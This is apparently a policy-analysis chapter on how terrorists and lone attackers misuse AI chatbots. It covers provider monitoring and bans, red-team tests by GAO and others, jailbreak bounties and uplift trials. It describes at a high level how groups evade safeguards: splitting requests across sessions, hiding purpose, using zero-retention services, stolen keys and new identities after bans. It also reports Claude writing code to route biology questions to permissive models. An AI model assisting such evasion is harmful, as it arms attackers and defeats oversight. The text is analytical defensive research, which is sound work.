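OpenAI searches for misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. Trained staff then review flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may warn users, restrict what they can share or close their accounts, and users can appeal.

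Account monitoring can reveal a harmful project even when each request looks harmless on its own. The case most relevant to armed groups in Anthropic's threat report involves a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The Houthi movement controls much of that region, but Anthropic does not name any organisation in its account of the case. The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. One project was a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres.

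Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The members hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions. They also test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. By then, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude.

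These records are better evidence than Boko Haram members' memories of what they asked, because they contain the requests themselves, in order. They also show how far a technically skilled group can get before a provider removes it.

Providers can only monitor conversations they can read. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no copy of their conversations. One platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of requests that virologists sent from countries Anthropic does not serve. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks, so their traffic came from a legitimate customer's account. An attacker's own accounts can also look normal. Of nine accounts that Anthropic linked to Russian freelancers building software for attack drones, eight had done only ordinary work.

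Bans often don't last either. Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026, but its operator regained access within days and was soon using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

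### Testing before release

Developers test a model before release to decide how much protection it needs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the largest such tests, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 specialists assessed them. The researchers argue for setting the criteria for dangerous uplift before collecting any data, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The findings led to new training examples aimed at the weaknesses the test revealed and to an updated content moderation system.

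Recruiting hundreds of participants and dozens of specialists is expensive and slow. The paper warns that the scoring and thresholds will probably need recalibration as models improve, so a developer cannot simply rely on an old result. A written plan is also weaker evidence of what participants could do than an attempt to carry it out.

Developers must then decide whether their safeguards are strong enough for the danger the tests reveal. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose a way to do this. A developer asks skilled testers to break the safeguards and estimates how much effort that takes. It then uses the estimate in a model of uplift to calculate how much the extra effort would reduce misuse. The result will be unreliable if the developer misjudges how much effort attackers will tolerate.

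Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act if a model is obviously risky without technically crossing it. Companies do sometimes give up a release, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Outsiders still have trouble judging these decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, and found that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

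### Ordinary attacks get less protection

Developers aim their strongest safeguards, and most of their testing, at CBRN weapons and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that developers' safety frameworks typically require extra measures once a model reaches a capability threshold for extreme harm. The ability to help someone choose a target or a rifle does not count toward such a threshold.

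Developers rely mostly on refusal training and general monitoring to prevent their models from being used for conventional attacks. Anthropic announced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development only around the time of its September 2026 report. These should help catch requests like those the Boko Haram factions made about bombs, but they will do little about questions on vehicle repair or troop movements.

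A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded five, shows why misuse can be hard to block. Florida's attorney general says the suspect asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find online. Almost everyone who asks when a campus is busy has a harmless reason, so a classifier that blocked the question would mostly block legitimate users. The question is more suspicious when it follows several about ammunition, but the system can detect that only if it considers them together.

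On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also said it would restrict reconstructions of past mass attacks, including details of the weapons and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The second rule seems easier to justify than a ban on questions about crowds, because few people need that much detail about a past attacker's equipment, but it will still inconvenience some researchers and journalists.

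### Threat reports and warnings to other companies

After banning a group of users, a company may publish what it learned. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, biology and, for the first time, conventional weapons. OpenAI's February report described bans on accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

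In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel welcomed Anthropic's openness and was most encouraged that the company had detected and disrupted the attempts it described. But Anthropic's report covers only detected misuse, so it cannot show what share of attempts the company caught. Anthropic also says that it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones. "Disrupted" can cover different results. In the weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the user, which in Yemen happened after the rocket test.

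The reports show other developers what to look for. When the people in the weapons cases had also used other companies' products, Anthropic shared its findings with those companies so that they could act too. This addresses part of the problem Juelich described, in which fighters refused by one chatbot tried another. Sharing findings works only if the other company checks the warning and is willing to ban a paying customer.

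Anthropic also shares some findings with governments. This is more useful than alerting local police when the threat is a foreign armed group, since local police can do little about a cell in Yemen. But they may be the only people who can intervene in time when the threat is a lone attacker.

### Reporting users to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content, and human reviewers examined it. Staff recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Canadian court filings that Bond describes. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

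According to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), OpenAI had judged that the account did not meet its standard for a referral, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The decision also involved users' privacy. Al-Sibai reports that many users were furious when OpenAI publicly described, in August 2025, its practice of reviewing conversations and sometimes reporting them to police.

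After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user might pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which the company's system for detecting banned users had missed. OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public.

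In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, further work on the referral criteria and more local support for people in distress. It said it had first changed the criteria "several months ago", but did not answer when Global News asked for the date. If the change came before February, OpenAI could have checked its old bans against the new criteria while there was still time. Solomon later said the company would review past cases in this way, but its spokesperson did not specifically confirm that to BetaKit.

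British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). That month, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covered claims that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed an allegation that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these accounts are accurate, the model's refusal training also failed, and calling the police would have been a last chance to correct earlier mistakes.

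OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many involved a real plan. A lower threshold for referrals would catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Geist argues that companies should be more transparent instead of just reporting more users.

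## Do the safeguards hold when tested?

The safeguards don't hold reliably. Three groups outside the AI companies have tested whether chatbots will help plan an attack, and each got harmful help from most of the products or models it tried. The tests differ too much in method for their headline figures to be compared directly. None was designed to measure the strongest safeguards, the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers have done better, though mostly in tests that a developer organised.

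### The government's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran its test in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and released the results on 18 November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators tested the four most used generative AI platforms as of April, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which one produced which plan.

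All four platforms produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. Two described a vehicle bomb and suggested a specific building, date and time. The other two identified particular substations, one for a drone attack and one for an attack with firearms, but were vaguer about timing.

Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got round the safeguards every time, using techniques that GAO calls common but does not explain. Some reactions came too late to matter. One platform locked the investigators' account only after supplying the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Another erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake.

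A chatbot can write a confident plan that would never work, so the investigators also checked whether the plans were viable. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they did their own research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. The experts also helped decide which parts of the plans investigators could check safely. GAO concluded that the information from all four platforms was enough to plan and execute an attack. This check was stronger than those in most chatbot tests, but it still assessed only written plans.

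The investigators tested each platform only once, ABC News reports. One success shows that a safeguard can be defeated, but gives little indication of how often. If all four platforms were equally likely to fail against a determined investigator, four successes in four attempts would be consistent with any failure rate above about 47% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05. The test therefore rules out safeguards that nearly always hold, but it can't distinguish those that fail half the time from those that always fail.

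The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. They also disputed parts of the report. One objection was that the test had no control group to show whether investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. According to Raw Story, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that the investigators had used a paid American account, which it said carries a "lower risk profile" and falls under different moderation rules.

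The first objection is a good one. GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" and says that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. But "weeks or months" is an estimate, because nobody timed a second team working without a chatbot. SpaceXAI's point is weaker, because an armed group can pay for a subscription, and Boko Haram's units had paid ones. If paying customers in the United States face lighter checks, an attacker has a reason to become one or to look like one.

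### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot

GAO's investigators kept going until they had a plan, whereas Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that tracks attacks involving AI, asked each model each question only once in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot, published on 1 July 2026, covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the 27 were versions whose safeguards other people had removed. Graders marked nearly 2,500 responses to English-language questions about 26 of the roughly 150 ways of misusing AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed.

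The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. Around a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help that a web search would not easily turn up. The remaining responses, roughly one in ten, neither fully refused nor gave much useful help.

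The two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests, pull the average up. If every model answered the same number of questions, and every compliant answer from those two counted as usable help, leaving them out would lower the average from a third to about 28%. That is still high for questions asked without any attempt to get round a safeguard.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on several other kinds of weapon. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning. Developers also pay less attention to the ordinary work of an armed group in their own testing.

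The most quoted result comes from a test that gave models the same request with an openly harmful purpose, a harmless purpose or no stated purpose. The models complied 17% of the time when users said they wanted to do harm and 42% of the time when users claimed to be doing research. The technical content was the same, so a dangerous answer was equally dangerous in both cases. What users say is poor evidence of who they are, so a safeguard that depends on it will mostly stop people who admit they are planning an attack.

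However, developers intend some of that rise. Terrorism researchers would have little use for a model that treated them exactly like self-declared terrorists. The organisation considered every request in the pilot harmful, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect mark. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much useful work a developer would have to give up to bring the 42% down.

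#### The comparison with web search

Tech Against Terrorism tried to answer the objection that the companies later raised against GAO. For each request, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders then compared the model's answer with the search results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the organisation also had to consider whether the answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer would not help anyone.

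On those weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information the search had found. Nine gave at least one answer that was technically accurate and detailed enough to act on.

This is better than no comparison, but the result depends on how good the search was. An agent that misses a specialist forum or a scanned manual makes the model look more helpful than it is. The time limit also matters, because someone planning an attack may have months. A model that beats an afternoon of searching saves the attacker time, but doesn't necessarily provide anything the attacker couldn't have found otherwise. The "at least one" measure also rises with the number of questions. If a model gives one bad answer in a hundred, testers will probably see one if they ask 200 questions, but probably not if they ask 20.

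### What "fail" means in the October run

In October the organisation tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which began with a plain statement that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. Three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark.

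"Three in five models failed" is therefore quite different from "three in five answers were dangerous". The first criterion is very strict. If a model gives a complete answer to a share p of mass-casualty requests, and testers ask n of them independently, its chance of failing on that criterion is:

chance of failing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A hypothetical model that answers 1 in 200 such requests would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of failing a test that contains 200 of them, because a single answer is enough to fail. The standard is this strict because an attacker needs only one complete answer, and averaging it with 199 refusals would hide it.

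The failure rate also depends on which models the testers included. Every model modified to remove its safeguards failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), so including more of them would have raised the overall rate without any change in the products most people use. Meta replied that its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies forbid harmful uses. Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, said it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules but that some of the report's recommendations could undermine open research.

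The October report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Former Boko Haram members named products from several large AI companies, so this finding seems to apply only to the particular versions tested and is not evidence that such groups have avoided AI.

Tech Against Terrorism paid for the pilot itself, so no developer could use funding to influence the results. But it has an interest in the benchmark's success, because it has offered to help developers add its list of misuses to their pre-release testing.

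### Ten chatbots and a user who seems dangerous

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN's investigations unit ran a test closer to a conversation a lone attacker might have with a chatbot. In late 2025, their researchers posed as users interested in violence and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues and party offices, set in the United States and Europe. The researchers included clues to the user's intentions, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of violent misogynists.

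Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude was also the only one that consistently tried to talk the user out of an attack, doing so in 76% of its responses, and it often suggested a crisis helpline. Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

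OpenAI objected to the test's method. One fair complaint is that "helped" covers answers of very different value. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to users who had shown an interest in school violence. Many schools publish such maps, and an attacker who is a pupil there hardly needs one. Counting a map as assistance alongside detailed advice about rifles makes the percentages hard to interpret.

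But the complaint doesn't invalidate the test. CCDH and CNN wanted to know whether a chatbot would connect a harmless-looking question with the alarming things the same user had just written. A person at a school's front desk would hesitate to give a map to someone who had been talking about shootings. The chatbots had that kind of context, and most still answered. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about rifles. This is another example of hedged compliance, from a different test and a different model.

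OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would become more cautious after warning signs in a user's recent chats, a change that addresses this weakness. The CCDH test took place almost a year earlier, so it cannot show whether the change works.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, spring 2026 | 4 chatbot services | Persistent effort to get a full plan, one run each | All 4 gave a plan GAO judged viable |
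| Tech Against Terrorism, pilot, July 2026 | 27 models | Single questions, no follow-up | Usable help in about a third of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 models | Hundreds of requests | Three in five failed |
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | 10 chatbots | Conversations with clues about intent | 8 helped in more than half of responses |

Claude ranked among the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, together with Falcon3 from the United Arab Emirates, and was one of the two chatbots that usually refused in the CCDH test. But it was also one of the four platforms that gave GAO a plan. These results are compatible because the first two tests measured how readily a model helps someone who asks, while GAO measured whether trained people could eventually get help.

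Two Meta products had very different results. The company's chatbot, Meta AI, helped in 97% of responses in the CCDH test, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released for download in 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for safety in October, according to The Express Tribune. Products from the same company can evidently behave very differently. A chatbot service may add instructions, web search and filters to the model it runs on, and each of these can change the answer. The questions also differed. Llama was given requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make, some with the intent stated, while Meta AI was given milder ones that only implied the user's intent.

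Small gaps in a ranking can also be due to chance. If the pilot's responses were spread evenly, each model answered about 92 questions. For a model that gave usable help a third of the time, the margin of error would be close to ten percentage points either way. Two models five points apart might rank in the opposite order on a different set of questions.

#### A refusal rate is not a measure of danger

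Tech Against Terrorism argues, in discussing its own figures, that the severity of the help a model gives matters more than how often it refuses. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests but answers the other five with accurate instructions for a weapon, while another refuses only 60 and answers the other 40 with material from an encyclopaedia. The second model has a far worse refusal rate, but the first would be more useful to an attacker.

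The harm a failed safeguard could do also depends on how capable the model is. A small, old model that complies with a request may get the chemistry wrong, whereas a leading model may get it right. As models improve, a developer can therefore report steady refusal rates from one release to the next while the potential harm rises, because each harmful answer the model gives is more useful.

#### Single questions understate the risk

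The pilot allowed no second attempt, but real users rephrase, ask for clarification and come back the next day. The models failed to refuse roughly 20% of questions about explosives. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten.

These figures are too high for many cases because attempts aren't independent in practice. A model that refuses a question once will probably refuse a close variant of it. Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the attacker. GAO's investigators lost an account that way, although by then they had what they wanted. A benchmark of single questions doesn't measure the effects of persistence or detection, and GAO's results suggest that persistent attackers often succeed when the provider is slow to act.

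#### Old models and free accounts

CCDH, CNN and GAO ran their tests before any of the closed models at the top of the December 2026 rankings came out. The companies may well be right that their safeguards have improved, but they haven't published a repeat of GAO's test to show it.

Testing one type of account can overstate or understate the risk from another. Free users often get a smaller model than subscribers do, and it may have weaker safeguards or be less able to help an attacker. SpaceXAI's reply to GAO suggests that paying customers can face lighter moderation. A test is good evidence about the type of account used and about what an attacker could have got that month. The results are still useful after the product changes, because people can keep using older models they have downloaded.

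### Do the strongest classifiers hold better?

At the time, developers' strictest classifiers mainly covered chemical and biological fields. GAO's bomb and substation scenarios fell outside those fields, so GAO tested defences that companies had invested less in.

Testers of the stronger classifiers usually look for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question in a forbidden field, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

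Anthropic offered a reward in 2024 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a lighter version, whose drawbacks it reported in early 2025. In automated tests, that version cut the success rate of attempted jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When the company opened it to the public for a week, four of 339 participants got through all eight stages of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

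The successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 did better. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

By late 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required had grown quickly. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

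Seven hours of work would deter many lone attackers, especially those without the experts' skill, but it is only one working day for an organisation. Even 1,700 hours is little more than four weeks of full-time work for ten people, and Boko Haram's AI units had between five and 20 members. Those members would have been far less skilled than professional testers, however. Companies also usually let testers continue after a failed attempt, whereas an attacker's failures can alert the provider and lead it to close the group's account. How much this hinders the group depends on how quickly the provider acts and how easily the group can open another account.

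## How much do the models add to what attackers could already do?

When a safeguard fails, the damage depends on whether the model's answer gives an attacker anything new. Companies often argue that it doesn't. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas bomber only public information, and it made the same point about the Florida State shooting. If everything in an answer is already online, blocking it doesn't stop attackers, but it does inconvenience people with legitimate uses for it, such as chemistry students and novelists.

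The Boston Marathon bombers killed people using instructions from al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire*, as Breaking Defense points out. They needed no chatbot, which supports the objection that models add little to what is already public. But it mattered that someone had collected the instructions and made them easy to follow, and a model can do that for almost any subject. GAO thought the chatbots in its test had saved time, even though the information was not new. Shorter preparation gives an attacker less time to lose interest, run out of money or attract attention.

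The objection that attackers could find the same information elsewhere is weakest when an attempt has failed. A reader can't learn from a manual why his own attempt failed, and the answer to a problem in one workshop may not be public anywhere. The cell in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket asked Claude about the apparent failure within hours. How much this helps depends on whether the model's diagnosis is right.

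A chatbot can also encourage someone to attack. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* recounts that he had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". Nobody can tell whether he would have gone to the castle anyway. The article argues that people become terrorists mainly through social life, and that technology alone rarely causes it. That is probably true in general, but someone with few people to talk to may be more open to a chatbot's approval.

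Even a useful answer does not necessarily make an attack more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how smaller wars might affect catastrophic terrorism, separates the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of the result. Put as a formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Technical help mostly affects an attack's chance of success, and only to the extent that success depends on knowledge. Encouragement, or a plan that makes an attack look easy, could increase the number of attempts, including ones that fail.

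### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give two groups the same task and the same amount of time. One group may use a model and the internet, and the other may use only the internet. The second group is what answers the public-information objection, because its members can find anything that a search engine can. The simplest measure is a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

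Researchers can measure what a model adds by comparing people who have it with people who don't. They assign people to the two groups at random so that one group doesn't start with more skill, and assessors should not know who had the model. The tasks are harmless substitutes for those in a real attack. If the success rate is twice as high with the model, that can mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so the rates matter as well as the ratio.

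Safeguards complicate the measurement because users may do badly when a model refuses to answer, even if the model is capable of helping. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. Many trials use models with some protections switched off for this reason, so they measure what a model could add if an attacker got past those protections.

### Trials on paper

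Some early studies of how much AI models help users had only eight to ten participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes Anthropic's 2025 trials, which tested whether Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

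Their own study used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without them. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

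Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), since the largest gain on any single test was only about fourfold. If so, someone who would answer 20% of questions correctly without a model would answer about 51% correctly with one, a large gain of about 2.5-fold.

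Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become their equals. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so some participants must have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

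The study has some weaknesses. Ten people did most of the written work, a few participants found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had a model. Some participants were new to biology but had experience testing language models. On one task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the gap between the groups.

### A trial in the laboratory

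In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each person had up to 156 hours in a working laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

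The five tasks represented the main laboratory work in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus produced was harmless. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers. GPT-5 was included for the last two weeks.

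Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The models seemed to help with growing cells, which 68.8% of the people with models managed, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average and got further through most of the procedures.

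The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

#### What the null result means

A result of four successes against five cannot show that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet-only group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

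The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it makes a very large average effect from those models unlikely, at least for novices working alone under these conditions.

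The two studies are compatible, because a model can raise a novice's score on written problems far more than it improves the same novice's laboratory work. But the studies used different people and tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from the laboratory work itself.

Both trials also used models that are now old. GPT-5, the strongest model any participant had, scores 24 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and help from other people, which would make it easier.

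#### What experts expected

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, a companion survey asked specialists and skilled forecasters to predict them. They expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if models passed certain tests of ability. Their judgement is useful because no trial can measure such an event. But forecasts like this call for caution, because people who overestimate how much a model helps a student in a laboratory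 may also overestimate how much it helps a terrorist.

### From one step to a whole attack

An attack needs more than one successful step. Suppose it has five: working out a method, correcting mistakes, getting money and materials, staying hidden, and having the nerve to go through with it. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5^5 of the time, or about 3%. A model that raises the first two steps to 70% gives:

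0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

All these numbers are invented, but they show how the parts fit together. The table changes some of them.

| Case | Two information steps | Other three steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% each | 50% each | 3.1% |
| With a model | 70% each | 50% each | 6.1% |
| Perfect information | 100% each | 50% each | 12.5% |
| Skilled group, no model | 90% each | 50% each | 10.1% |
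| Skilled group, with a model | 95% each | 50% each | 11.3% |
| Model use exposes the attacker | 70% each | 50%, 50% and 25% | 3.1% |

The model nearly doubles the chance of success, but only to about 6%. Even perfect information could not raise it above 12.5%, because success also depends on materials, money, secrecy and nerve. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a great deal of money, but its sarin attack killed far fewer people than a competent release in a crowded subway might have.

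A skilled group gains little because it already has most of the knowledge. A lone attacker might gain more in proportion, but from a very low starting chance of success. If each of the other three steps had only a 10% chance, the model would raise the lone attacker's chance of success from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

The last row shows the effect of a provider monitoring its users. If asking a model for help halves the attacker's chance of staying hidden, the benefit disappears.

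The number of attempts matters too. A hundred attempts would produce about three successes without a model and six with one. If twice as many people tried because the attack looked easy, there would be about twelve successes.

The steps affect one another. Someone who ruins a batch of material has to buy more, which costs money and gives a supplier or the police another chance to notice. A model that prevents the mistake therefore helps with several steps, and the simple calculation understates its value because it treats the steps as independent.

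### Efficiency or transformation?

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* makes the fullest sceptical case. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin wrote it for the May 2026 issue of *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They argue that generative AI makes some terrorist work faster and cheaper without changing what terrorists can do.

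They start from the idea of an affordance, meaning what a tool allows a particular user to do, whatever its designer intended. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA adapted a cheap Swiss parking timer for its bombs. The three argue that terrorists are inventive in this way but rarely work at the edge of scientific knowledge. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never shown a serious operational capability.

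The article also cites Tony Blair's repeated warnings about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Barack Obama's 2009 warning about terrorist cyberattacks. It finds no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers used knives and vehicles. When terrorists adopted new technology early, they used it mostly for communication, from newspapers to livestreaming.

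The three authors doubt that more propaganda will win many more recruits. People are hard to persuade, and terrorists now compete for attention with everyone else who can generate content. Jihadist groups also risk losing authority if supporters learn that a program wrote their religious messages. Internet access is also low in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. Only about 13% of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, and fewer than 20% in Mozambique.

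But chatbots are also cheap, familiar and easy to use, so if terrorists prefer tools like that, they should be quick to adopt them. The article concedes that models are easily available and that terrorists increasingly use them, so the disagreement is about what terrorists gain. A preference for simple tools suggests that they will mostly ask about vehicles, drones and ordinary explosives, as the Boko Haram factions reportedly did. Terrorists also want reliable tools, and chatbots do worse on this because they can give a confident wrong answer about explosives, which can kill the person who asked.

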